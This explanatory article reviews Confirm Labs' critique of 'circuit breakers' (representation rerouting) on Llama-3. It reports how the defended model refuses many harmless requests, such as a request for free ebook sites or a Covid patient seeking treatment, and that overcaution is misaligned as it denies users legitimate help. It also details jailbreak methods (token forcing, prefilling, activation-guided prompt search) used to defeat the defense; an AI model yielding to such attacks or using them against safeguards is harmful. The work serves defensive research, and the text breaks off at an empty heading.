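# Confirm Labs' "Breaking Circuit Breakers" and the robustness of representation rerouting

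## What does representation rerouting do, and what did its authors claim for it?

*Breaking Circuit Breakers* is a short research post in which T. Ben Thompson and Michael Sklar of Confirm Labs tested "circuit breakers", a defense meant to stop language models from producing harmful text. It appeared on LessWrong on 15 July 2024, a few days after Gray Swan AI published the defense's code and models. Thompson and Sklar found that the defended model refused many more harmless requests than it had without the defense. They also found that it was moderately vulnerable when they changed the reply an attack aims for, and that an attack guided by internal activations broke it easily. They described that attack in full the same month in *FLRT*.

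How much those findings hurt the defense depends on what it does inside a model, and on how much its authors had promised.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

In refusal training, developers use examples to teach a chat model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply anyway. People write some jailbreaks by hand, and programs find others by searching through thousands of candidate prompts.

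A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute with its internal activations, while a black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction when it describes attacks that extract private training data. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the main model discussed here, so it is realistic to assume that an attacker has white-box access to it.

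The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled a standard set of harmful requests and attacks to make these rates comparable across papers, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. A language model trained for the purpose judges whether each reply complies. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), this model agrees with human judges about as well as GPT-4 does.

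As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a vector of several thousand numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). This vector is called the token's representation at that layer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that refusal training teaches a model to enter a refusing state but leaves in place the representations that produce harmful text, so a jailbreak that gets around the refusal can still reach them. They proposed making those representations unusable. Some of the same researchers had published a well-known automated jailbreak in July 2023, and on Gray Swan's site Zou and colleagues present circuit breakers as an answer to it and to the jailbreaks that followed.

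### How the training works

Representation rerouting (RR) is the main technique in a family called "circuit breakers", and the one Confirm Labs tested. It starts with a finished chat model and keeps a frozen copy for comparison. In the copy being trained, RR adds LoRA adapters to every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20. These adapters are small matrices that sit beside the original weights, and training changes only them.

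Training uses two sets of text. For the circuit-breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and replies in many categories, then removed any that overlapped too closely with HarmBench's standard requests. The retain set contains text on which the model's behavior should stay the same. It draws on UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, and XSTest, a test set for exaggerated refusals. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues also added examples of correct refusals.

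Llama-3 posed a difficulty because it already refuses well. If the model reads a harmful request and then a harmful reply, the request may trigger its refusal mechanism, and the activations during the reply may differ from those after a jailbreak. The authors therefore deleted the request from some examples and kept the reply. The model then processes the harmful text as though it were its own answer, with nothing beforehand to trigger a refusal, roughly as it would after a successful jailbreak.

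Adding the request-free examples lowered the average ASR on Llama-3 across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusal examples out of the retain set lowered ASR to 0.6%, but it also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of instruction following, from 8.0 to 7.7.

At each training step both copies of the model read the same harmful text, and the training program compares their representations at layers 10 and 20. It uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. This is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The rerouting loss is

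L_s = ReLU(cos(old representation, new representation))

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. A cosine of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.8, and training adjusts the adapters to bring it down. A cosine of −0.3 gives a loss of 0, so training exerts no further pressure. The target is a right angle, and anything past it counts as good enough.

The loss rules out the representation's old direction but doesn't specify a new one, so an RR model under attack often produces junk instead of a polite refusal. In the paper's illustration, the reply opens with a compliant line and then becomes a string of end-of-text markers. Zou and colleagues mention routing harmful representations toward a refusal direction instead, but leave this to future work. The cosine also ignores vector length, and they observed that the vectors often became much longer once the circuit breaker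 had engaged, although the training did not target this.

For the retain set the measure is plain distance:

L_r = ‖old representation − new representation‖₂

This is stricter than a cosine, since it is zero only when the two vectors agree in length as well as direction. The full loss adds the two parts with weights that shift over the run. At step t out of T,

L = c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α·t/2T

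For Llama-3, the authors set α to 10 and T to 150. The rerouting and retain weights always sum to 10. They start at about 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 at step 75, and are equal at step 150, so the rerouting weight is never the smaller of the two. At step 75, a cosine of 0.8 on harmful text adds 7.5 × 0.8 = 6 to the total loss.

The order makes sense because the adapters do nothing at first. The two copies of the model have identical representations, so their cosine similarity is 1 and there is no damage to ordinary behavior for the retain loss to repair. Damage can only occur once rerouting starts to change the representations. The whole run took 20 minutes on a single A100 GPU, much less compute than adversarial training, where developers must repeatedly generate attacks and train against them.

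The authors also tested RMU, an earlier method for making models forget hazardous knowledge, as an alternative to the cosine loss. RMU pushes representations toward one fixed random vector. On Llama-3 it failed to converge. On Mistral-7B, the second model in the paper, it gave a lower average ASR than RR (2.8% against 7.0%), but it lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.1, while RR kept it at 7.5. So the authors argued that RR offered a better balance between robustness and usefulness, and did not claim it was the most robust option on every model.

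They also checked that the training had worked as intended. They supplied the opening of a harmful reply and compared the two versions of Llama-3 token by token. At layer 5, below the layers they had targeted, little changed. From layer 10 upward, the cosine similarity between the two versions' representations dropped sharply while the model was still reading the supplied opening. On Mistral, when they disguised a key word in the opening, the drop came later, partway through the model's own text. They say this later drop is common under attack, and that the model starts the harmful answer but lapses into nonsense before it gives any harmful information.

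### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested the models first on the harmful requests with no attack, and then under nine attacks. Five of the attacks use prompts written by people or other language models: hand-made jailbreaks, the automated methods AutoDAN, TAP-T and PAIR, and translations into six languages. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes compliance likely. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The input-embedding attack optimizes the vectors that enter the first layer, which need not correspond to real words, and the RepE attack alters the model's internal representations while it runs.

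The figures below are ASR in percent, except in the last row. R2D2 is a Mistral model trained specifically against GCG.

| | Llama-3 | Llama-3 + RR | Cygnet | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral + RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| Hand-made jailbreaks | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
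| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Multilingual | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Input embedding | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| RepE | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 |
| Average | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| MT-Bench score | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

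On Llama-3 the average fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, a cut of 90%, and on Mistral from 76.7% to 9.8%, a cut of 87%. MT-Bench scores barely changed. These results were remarkable for mid-2024, because earlier defenses had tended to gain robustness at a visible loss of ability. The other common failing was poor generalization to new attacks. R2D2 does slightly better than RR against GCG, the attack it was trained on, but complies with 68.7% of requests under TAP-T.

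The average combines very different attacks, and about two thirds of the improvement on Llama-3 comes from three rows: prefilling, input embedding and RepE. An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot mostly could not run these attacks, though anyone with the weights could. Without them, the average over the other seven rows still falls from 17.8% to 2.4%.

The authors also applied RR to a model that takes images as well as text, where it reduced compliance under an optimized image attack from 91.0% to 14.3%. On an agent version of Llama-3, RR reduced compliance from 82% to 14% when an attacker forced the model to begin a harmful function call.

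The strongest reported results are for Cygnet, a Llama-3-8B model that Gray Swan built by combining circuit breakers with other techniques for controlling representations. It scored 0.0 on every harmfulness test except the input-embedding attack, and it outperformed the original Llama-3 on the capability tests. Zou and colleagues say harmful output fell by roughly two orders of magnitude, though the averages show a drop closer to a factor of 50. They wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first convincing demonstration that the trade-off between capability and harmlessness could be substantially improved. Gray Swan kept Cygnet's weights closed, so outsiders could not rerun its white-box tests.

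### Why "attack-agnostic"?

Zou and colleagues made an ambitious claim about generalization. They called the method "attack-agnostic" because, they argued, the internal representation behind a harmful output does not depend on which attack elicited it. Endlessly many prompts might get a model to explain how to build a weapon, so a defender who trains against prompts will always miss some. Zou and colleagues reasoned that if the defender instead breaks the internal states the model needs to produce the explanation, the prompt no longer matters. The defender then needs good coverage of harmful outputs, which are a far smaller and better-defined set than all possible inputs.

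The claims assume that different attacks lead to the same internal states, or to states close enough to those in the training data. The results table supports this assumption, since RR was not trained on any of the nine attacks. But the attacks were unseen only in a limited sense. Zou and colleagues chose RR's settings by checking them against ready-made attack cases from HarmBench's validation set. They also took or adapted their attacks from earlier work on ordinary models. They did not design a new attack around the weaknesses of rerouting, which security researchers would call an adaptive attack and which is a harder test. Zou and colleagues also reported no error bars, as they acknowledge in the checklist of the version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

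The paper has good evidence that the training data needs to cover many kinds of harm. The authors split the harmful training data into six categories and trained a separate Llama-3 on each. The model trained only on cybercrime examples had an average attack success rate of 4.4% on cybercrime and 80.1% on misinformation. The one trained only on chemical and biological examples had 1.6% in its own category and 73.3% on misinformation. Training on a broad category of general harm carried over much better, and its worst result was 20.6%. Harmful outputs seem to come from many regions of the model's representations more than from one shared harmful state, so the training data must reach enough of those regions.

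Zou and colleagues stated two limits. The method addresses attacks that try to extract harmful content, meaning content the model should never produce for anyone, and does not defend against attacks that only try to make an image classifier pick the wrong label. They also limited their claim of dramatically better robustness to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one reply. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the co-authors worked, introduced the method to general readers in a newsletter issue, *Supreme Court Decision Could Limit Federal Ability to Regulate AI*, and cautioned that no single approach was likely to be a perfect or permanent solution.

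## Does the defended model refuse more harmless requests?

RR left Llama-3's MT-Bench score almost unchanged, but MT-Bench does not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal separately and found a small increase. Thompson and Sklar used a different set of prompts and found a very large increase. The results differ mainly because the two sets of prompts have little in common, and measurement error explains little of the gap.

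### The two tests

Zou and colleagues tested 500 English, non-toxic requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama-3 refused 2.2% of them before RR and 6.2% after. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, while the adversarially trained R2D2 refused 10.6%. Zou and colleagues acknowledged the increase but noted that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

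Confirm Labs tested prompts from or-bench-80k, a set of 80,000 harmless prompts that look sensitive. Llama-3 refused 4% of the tested prompts before representation rerouting and 38.5% after.

A reader of the post noticed that the two datasets rank the models differently, since the RR model refuses much less than Claude 3 Opus on WildChat but not on OR-Bench. Thompson then collected refusal rates for five models on both, using 200 English WildChat entries labeled non-toxic in the dataset. The table gives these rates in percent, with the original 500-request test in the first column.

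| | WildChat, 500 requests | WildChat, 200 requests | or-bench-80k subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3 + RR | 6.2 | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.6 | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | 2.5 | 1.5 |

On 200 prompts, 5.5% and 9% are 11 and 18 refusals. Treating the two models' results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

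√(0.055 × 0.945/200 + 0.09 × 0.91/200) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the increase therefore runs from about −1.6 to +8.6 points, so this sample alone can't distinguish a small increase from none. (A paired comparison, which counts only the prompts where the two models behaved differently, might be sharper.) The 500-request test does better. Its 11 and 31 refusals give an interval of roughly 1.5 to 6.5 points, so the increase on ordinary requests is probably real. On OR-Bench, chance is not a serious explanation. Even with only 100 prompts, a gap of 34.5 points would be more than six standard errors wide.

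### Why the datasets disagree

Random samples of natural prompts, such as those in WildChat, produce very few refusals, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) generated prompts for *OR-Bench* instead. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. After removing duplicates, they had the same model rewrite each request as five harmless ones that might still set off a refusal. One of the resulting prompts is a request for legitimate ways to keep one's assets from being discovered.

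Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was safe. Some harmful prompts will have slipped through, but probably not many. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. That is far too few to explain a refusal rate of 38.5%.

Older commercial models refused more of the full set than the RR model did. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo refused 49% of the prompts, and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. RR seems to have made Llama-3 more cautious, bringing it closer to chatbots from 2023.

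Thompson read every prompt in the 200 from WildChat that at least one of the five models had refused, and concluded that most had little to do with toxicity. For example, Claude models declined to write fiction about copyrighted characters, while GPT-4o wrote it. This makes Claude 3 Opus a poor baseline for RR. Its 20.6% refusal rate partly reflects a different policy on copyright, and is little evidence of how either model handles harmless questions about drugs or weapons.

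The methods for labeling refusals also differ. Zou and colleagues searched the replies for typical refusal phrases. For RR models they also used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. This can catch the junk that RR models sometimes produce instead of a refusal. Thompson used GPT-4o to label the WildChat replies and found that it had labeled a fair number as refusals when the model had plainly answered. Other cases were ambiguous, such as a reply from Claude that asked for clarification. Thompson couldn't say whether the errors made the differences between models look larger or smaller.

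Labeling errors could affect the WildChat result, where the effect is only about four points. When Cui and colleagues compared keyword matching with GPT-4's judgments on samples of their own data, the refusal rates differed by 2.4 points for one model and 1.2 for another. Errors of that size can't explain the OR-Bench result.

Both results could be right if only a small share of ordinary requests resemble OR-Bench prompts. Suppose that share is 12% and RR changes nothing for the rest. A 34.5-point rise on that 12% would raise the overall refusal rate by 0.12 × 34.5 ≈ 4.1 points, about the increase in the 500-request test. The 12% is an assumption chosen to fit the numbers, and it may well be too high. At 3%, the overall rise would be only about one point, and the other extra refusals would have to come from more ordinary requests. Thompson found one such refusal when a user asked for two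 websites with free ebooks. Llama-3 suggested Project Gutenberg, and the RR model refused.

### Training data and over-refusal

XSTest was part of RR's retain set, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how the RR model treats sensitive-looking prompts it was not trained on.

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, tested the released RR model on XSTest and on benign prompts from WildJailbreak, which look harmful but have no harmful intent. On XSTest, Llama-3 complied with 85.1% of the prompts before RR and 85.8% after. On the WildJailbreak prompts, its compliance fell from 92.0% to 52.4%. The Mistral version's compliance fell less, from 100% to 82%. A different team ran these tests, with different prompts and GPT-4 as the judge, so Confirm Labs' finding is unlikely to be a quirk of OR-Bench.

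Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's text as well as to the assistant's reply, which may contribute to the extra refusals. Training therefore disrupts the model's representations of harmful questions, and those of harmless questions on the same subjects may be close enough to be disrupted too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a similar explanation in *X-Boundary*. They plotted representations from layer 10 of Llama-3 after circuit-breaker training and saw some borderline but harmless examples mixed in with harmful ones. A two-dimensional plot of such long vectors can mislead, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

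### How bad are the extra refusals?

One commenter on the Confirm Labs post doubted that these refusals were a flaw. The commenter suggested that asking how to install Python "without unauthorized access" sounds suspicious, so a model might reasonably decline. Thompson agreed that developers have to decide which requests are acceptable.

Some of the refusals in Thompson's own examples are harder to defend. The RR model refused a user who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted help getting treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused when a user merely mentioned that a neighbor dealt drugs and liked guns and explosives, while Llama-3 responded with sympathy. Thompson wrote these prompts to test a hypothesis, so they show that the failure exists but not how common it is.

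The hypothesis was that RR had made the model react more to particular words, such as "illegal", and less to the request as a whole. Another commenter objected that this left out a great deal. The RR model correctly refuses a question about putting one's boss "to sleep forever", which contains no obvious trigger word, and it also refuses harmful requests translated into French. I think both observations can be true, since the model recognizes harmful meaning without the usual words, but Thompson's examples show that those words can also make it refuse harmless requests.

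Even the smaller WildChat increase, four points, would be noticeable in an ordinary chatbot, because it means 40 more refusals per thousand harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, with a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless queries. The comparison with RR is only rough, because the models, attacks and requests were all different. Those classifiers also required 23.7% more computation, whereas RR adds none after training.

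### Is the model more robust, or just stricter?

Over-refusal also affects how much credit RR deserves for its low attack success rates. A model might assign each request a level of suspicion and refuse everything above some threshold. A jailbreak would then work by disguising a harmful request until its level falls below the threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, some of those disguised requests will fail, and the attack success rate will drop. But the model will be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and it will refuse more of both.

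In reply to the commenter who defended the refusals, Thompson argued that which requests a model refuses is a separate question from how hard its refusals are to bypass, but that refusing more requests is the easiest way to make attacks harder. The improvement from RR therefore looks smaller after accounting for the extra refusals. Thompson still called circuit breakers a major step forward in adversarial defense.

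There is good evidence that this trade-off is common. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the models identically. When they added a system prompt telling models to be helpful and safe, GPT-3.5-turbo refused about 35% more toxic prompts and about 55% more harmless ones. Mistral's large model refused about 20% more toxic prompts and about 10% more harmless ones, so the trade-off is much smaller for some models than for others.

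Zou and colleagues ran an experiment that partly answers the objection, although they designed it for another purpose. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect harmful activations and replace the reply with a refusal. They set the probes' thresholds so that the refusal rate on WildChat roughly matched that of the RR model, at 6.2% for Llama-3. Over five test conditions, including one with no attack, average ASR was 32.6% for the original model, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe, and 3.1% with RR.

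So at equal strictness on ordinary requests, RR was more robust than either probe. But even the linear probe achieved about 80% of RR's reduction, and strictness was matched only on WildChat. RR may have been much stricter than the probes on borderline prompts, where Confirm Labs found the problem. Matching the thresholds on OR-Bench instead would be a better test.

Much of the over-refusal seems avoidable. Yousefpour and colleagues later retrained circuit breakers on Llama-3 with a different data mixture. The new version complied with 89.2% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 52.4% for the released RR model, and its average ASR over eight attacks was nearly the same (8.6% against 8.0%). Their own method, RepBend, also reached 89.2% compliance, with an ASR of 3.1%. Both models were trained on other WildJailbreak prompts, which gave them an advantage. On Mistral, the retrained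 circuit breakers also refused fewer benign prompts than the released version, but ASR rose from 11.7% to 19.2%.

Lu and colleagues changed the training data one step at a time. Their Llama-3 trained on ordinary circuit-breaker data refused 14.3% of OR-Bench prompts, up from 8.0% for the original model. This rise was much smaller than the one Confirm Labs measured on the released model, so training details or the choice of test prompts must matter a good deal. Adding harmful material from multi-turn conversations raised refusals to 36.0%, while ASR under one multi-turn attack fell from 36.5% to 16.5%. So far, the model had become both safer and more likely to refuse harmless requests, as the strictness argument would predict.

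Lu and colleagues then added 500 harmless borderline prompts, with helpful answers, to the retain set. Refusals on OR-Bench fell to 11.7%, and ASR did not rise. A further loss term, which separates the representations of refusals from those of harmless borderline answers, brought refusals back to 8.0% with ASR at 16.5%. However, the added prompts came from or-bench-80k, so they share a style with the test set even though overlaps were removed. On PHTest, a separate collection of harmless prompts that look suspicious, the final model refused 28.7%, about twice the original model's 13.7%. Adding borderline prompts alone did raise ASR on Mistral, from 11.5% to 30.0% under another multi-turn attack, and the extra loss term was needed to bring it back down to 13.5%.

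## How did Confirm Labs get past the defense, and how strong is the evidence?

Thompson and Sklar rated the RR model moderately vulnerable to changing the reply an attack aims for, and highly vulnerable to their attack guided by internal activations. The evidence for both ratings is thin, because the first result came from a single request and their LessWrong summary gives no success rate for the second.

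### Token forcing

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text it continues. If a reply begins by agreeing to a harmful request, the rest will often comply too. Many automated attacks exploit this. The attacker chooses an opening for the reply, and a program keeps altering the prompt to make that opening more likely. Thompson and Sklar call this token forcing. The program tries to maximize

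L_F = (1/F) Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where F is the number of tokens in the opening, and p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. L_F is the opening's average log-probability. It is 0 if the model is certain to begin that way, and it becomes more negative as the opening becomes less likely.

The choice of opening matters a great deal. In an example from Thompson and Sklar, undefended Llama-3 is given a harmful request with no attack added. The probability that its reply begins with "Here" is 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is 500 million times the probability for "Sure", 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. In log probability, that is a gap of about 20 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). In a ten-token opening, if the other nine tokens are equally likely either way, the average log probability per token starts 2 nats lower with "Sure".

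Thompson and Sklar expect the search to need much less effort when the opening begins with "Here". An attack that fails with one opening might therefore succeed with another, so testing a model with only one kind of opening may overstate its robustness. But the probabilities come from the ordinary Llama-3 and may be quite different in the RR model.

A nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee a jailbreak, because the score covers only the first few words of the answer and the attacker wants all of it. Llama-2 and Phi-3, two models with strong refusal training, often produced the forced opening and then refused. Sometimes the search found a prompt that contained part of the opening, and the model repeated it. This improved the score without making the model more likely to help.

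This problem should be worse for someone attacking the RR model, since rerouting aims to disrupt a harmful answer after it has begun. The prefilling results support this. Prefilling guarantees the opening, as perfect token forcing would, yet Zou and colleagues got harmful answers on only 3.3% of requests this way. A generic opening is evidently not enough to break the RR model, at least when the prompt is an ordinary harmful request.

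### The fourth opening

Thompson, who comments on LessWrong as tbenthompson, explained there that the first result was labeled a "moderate vulnerability" because it had been very easy to find an opening that worked. The first two openings were conventional affirmative phrases, the third began with a refusal and then reversed it, and the fourth succeeded. The example in the summary that mikes posted is more specific to the request and starts directly with the first step of the answer.

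Zou and colleagues tested prefilling with generic openings that restated the request as an announcement. They noted that an attacker could do better in practice by supplying specific text from the answer itself, but they reported no success rate for that version. The 3.3% figure therefore applies only to prefilling with generic openings.

A single success after four attempts says little about how often the method works. Zou and colleagues reported that GCG, which also uses token forcing, succeeded on 2.5% of requests. Suppose that each of four openings had an independent 2.5% chance of working on a given request. The chance that at least one would work is

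1 − 0.975⁴ ≈ 0.096

or roughly 10%. Confirm Labs' result would therefore be somewhat surprising if the original figure held for every opening, but not extraordinary. The assumption of independence is also generous to the attacker, because a request that resists one opening will probably resist similar ones.

Thompson and Sklar may well have found an opening that works on most requests. To show that, they would need to test it, or a version adapted to each request, on many requests they hadn't used to choose it.

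### Did the original paper test only token forcing?

The LessWrong summary overstates how many of the attacks in the circuit-breaker paper rely on token forcing. It describes all of them that way, but the paper's list includes attacks that don't.

GCG and the input-embedding attack fit the description, and Zou and colleagues write that the two use the same loss function. AutoDAN also fits, but it uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable prompts, scoring them by how likely the model is to begin its response with a chosen opening. Prefilling depends on an opening but doesn't optimize anything.

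The other attacks on the text models don't maximize the probability of an opening. The manual jailbreaks and translations involve no search against the model, and RepE doesn't change the prompt. PAIR revises a prompt based on the target's replies, and TAP-T reuses prompts from a similar automated process.

With RR, none of these attacks succeeded on more than 8.7% of requests to Llama-3. A poor choice of opening can't explain these low rates, so Confirm Labs' finding leaves much of the original evidence intact.

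It does weaken the evidence from GCG, the only attack in the set that used the model's gradients to search for text prompts. If GCG failed partly because it was given a hard target, the 2.5% figure understates what an attacker with the weights could do with a text prompt. Prefilling and the embedding attack can't provide the missing evidence, since each requires more control over the model than an ordinary user has.

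### The attack guided by activations

For their second attack, Thompson and Sklar replaced most of the token-forcing objective with a form of distillation, which normally means training one model to imitate another. Here they kept the model's weights fixed and searched for a prompt that makes the model imitate a copy of itself without safety training.

The attacker first makes that copy by briefly fine-tuning the model on harmful answers, which takes little compute and undoes most of its refusal training. The copy then writes the beginning of an answer to the harmful request. Finally, a program searches for a prompt that gives the original model internal activations similar to the copy's when both read that answer. The search still forces the first few tokens of the reply, but after that it favors prompts that make the original model process the answer as a compliant model would. A second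 version of the attack matches the two models' output probabilities instead, but Confirm Labs used the activation version on the RR model.

Thompson and Sklar give several reasons why imitation should work better than token forcing. The search is rewarded less for reproducing one exact string, so success should carry over better to the rest of the answer. The target text is also more natural for the model because it comes from a close copy of that model, which largely removes the problem of choosing an opening by hand.

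There is also reason to expect the activation attack to work against RR in particular. RR training turns the representations of harmful text away from their directions in the original model. The attack rewards prompts that bring the model's representations close, in both length and direction, to those of a model that answers harmful requests. It therefore targets almost exactly the change that RR introduced, which makes it much closer to an adaptive attack than GCG is, even though Thompson and Sklar developed it mainly on other models.

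Before the code came out, Fabien Roger had suggested in *Fabien's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, that this kind of attack would be stronger. Roger thought an RR model must contain something like an internal classifier for harmful text, and that GCG would struggle to optimize through the scrambled activations that follow when the classifier triggers. Attacking the classifier directly would avoid this difficulty. Some of Roger's other predictions failed, including that attacks would work much better if the adversarial text came before the request. The success of the activation attack fits Roger's account but doesn't show that the RR model contains a distinct classifier.

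A reader of the Confirm Labs post asked why anyone would use the attack when the fine-tuned copy already answers harmful requests. Thompson agreed that fine-tuning is enough to get harmful text from an open model. The attack has other uses, such as producing examples for defensive training and finding which parts of a model are vulnerable. Thompson saw jailbreak research as mostly relevant to models with private weights, whose developers can use white-box attacks to find weaknesses before outsiders do.

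The attacker uses the model's activations only to guide the search, without editing them, and then submits an ordinary prompt. The RepE attack, by contrast, needs access to the model's internals for every reply.

### Fluent prompts

Prompts found by GCG usually look like gibberish, so a developer can block many of them by filtering out text with very high perplexity. Thompson and Sklar therefore made their search favor prompts to which language models assign high probability. They report that the RR model was still easy to break.

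A low-perplexity prompt doesn't always read naturally. The search sometimes found text that one model rated as likely but people would find meaningless, or it repeated the same token dozens of times. Thompson and Sklar addressed this by averaging the ratings of several models and penalizing repetition. However, they used neither measure in the runs that produced their main success rates, and the prompts from those runs contain frequent repetition. These prompts would pass a simple perplexity filter, but a person reading them might well notice something odd.

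### Success rates on other models

Thompson and Sklar's main results are impressive, but none is for the RR model. Their attack succeeded on 99.4% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench for Vicuna-7B, 96.0% for Llama-2-7B and 93.5% for undefended Llama-3-8B. It reached 95.4% on Phi-3-mini, with less fluent prompts. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests on Llama-2, where they compared methods.

The paper's one sentence on RR reports that in "initial experiments" the model had not proved robust to Confirm Labs' techniques. The 93.5% figure for Llama-3 is not a success rate against circuit breakers.

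The figure does show how much stronger this attack is than GCG, which succeeded on 44.5% of requests for undefended Llama-3 in Zou and colleagues' tests. Those tests used different requests and a different judge. RR cut GCG's rate about 18-fold, to 2.5%. The same reduction would cut the new attack's rate from 93.5% to about 5%, and an attacker would typically have to try about twenty requests before one worked. That is hard to reconcile with a model that breaks "easily", so RR probably gives much less protection against this attack than against GCG, though a verbal description isn't enough to work out how much less.

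### The argument over one example

One commenter on the LessWrong post thought the token-forcing experiment supported very little, because Thompson and Sklar had in effect tuned their attack on one request and then tested it on the same request. Thompson didn't dispute this and replied that the label "moderate" reflected how little searching the attack had needed.

The same commenter pointed out that a person or a second model had to write a plausible opening, and argued that developers could easily train against such openings. Thompson doubted it, because there are many ways to begin a harmful answer without refusing, and Thompson knew of no model that had come close to resisting them all. The commenter then clarified that this training would be easy to try, but did not claim to know how well it would generalize. Neither offered a test. Thompson's position seems stronger, because an attacker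 needs only one opening that the training fails to cover. The need for a second model is also a small obstacle, since the distillation attack shows that a copy of the model, modified with little effort, can write the opening.

Another commenter defended using single examples because circuit breakers are meant to withstand adversaries, who look for the worst case. One success should therefore count for more than it would in a test of ordinary ability. The critic accepted that the example showed something, but wanted to know how much harder RR had made the attacker's job. If GCG needed four times as many runs, with a hand-picked opening for each request, and still worked only some of the time, the critic would consider that a very strong result for circuit breakers.

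Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different claims. Zou and colleagues claimed that RR's protection doesn't depend on the particular attack. Testing this requires success rates for several openings on the same set of requests, with equal computing effort for each, so a single jailbreak isn't enough. One success would refute a claim that no prompt can break the model, but they made no such claim, and their own table includes successful attacks.

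Thompson and Sklar estimate that their activation or distillation attacks cost less than $1 for one request on a model of this size, and their main runs took about 15 minutes on an H100 GPU. Four such runs would cost less than $4. This is only a rough guide for RR, because the estimate comes from models without it and excludes the time a person spends choosing openings. Still, a fourfold increase would hardly matter to someone who wants the answer to one dangerous question.

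Getting access to the weights may be a greater obstacle than cost. Thompson and Sklar also optimized a single prompt against Llama-2, Phi-3 and Vicuna together. It worked on 88% to 90% of new requests for those three models, but on only 3% for undefended Llama-3, which was not used in the optimization. It worked on 12% to 15% for three versions of GPT-4. A defended model whose weights are private could thus be much safer from this method than one that anybody can download.

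The critic's other concern was false positives, in which a reply looks like a jailbreak but lacks the detailed knowledge that would make it harmful. RR models are especially prone to this because they sometimes agree to a request and then produce nonsense. When Roger repeated the embedding attack on 50 requests, an automatic judge counted 50% to 56% of them as successes, depending on where the adversarial input went. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6%. Roger later attributed the difference to his having trusted the judge, whereas Zou and colleagues had checked its verdicts by hand. Thompson and Sklar graded their AdvBench results with GPT-4o, which they found more reliable than searching for fixed phrases, but a person has to read the answers to support a claim about RR.

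Thompson viewed RR more favorably than the post's title suggests. Llama-2 and Phi-3, the hardest open models Confirm Labs had attacked until then, had also failed after a change of opening. Thompson took this as evidence that current defenses generalize poorly beyond their training examples, but thought circuit breakers generalized better than most.

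## What did later tests find, and how did the defense's authors respond?

Confirm Labs reported that the RR model broke easily but gave no success rate. Over the next two years, other teams tested the model with several kinds of attack and reported success rates from 51.7% to 100%, compared with an average of 3.8% in Zou and colleagues' own tests. Some of these later tests also suggest that RR made attacks harder to carry out.

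### A stronger embedding attack

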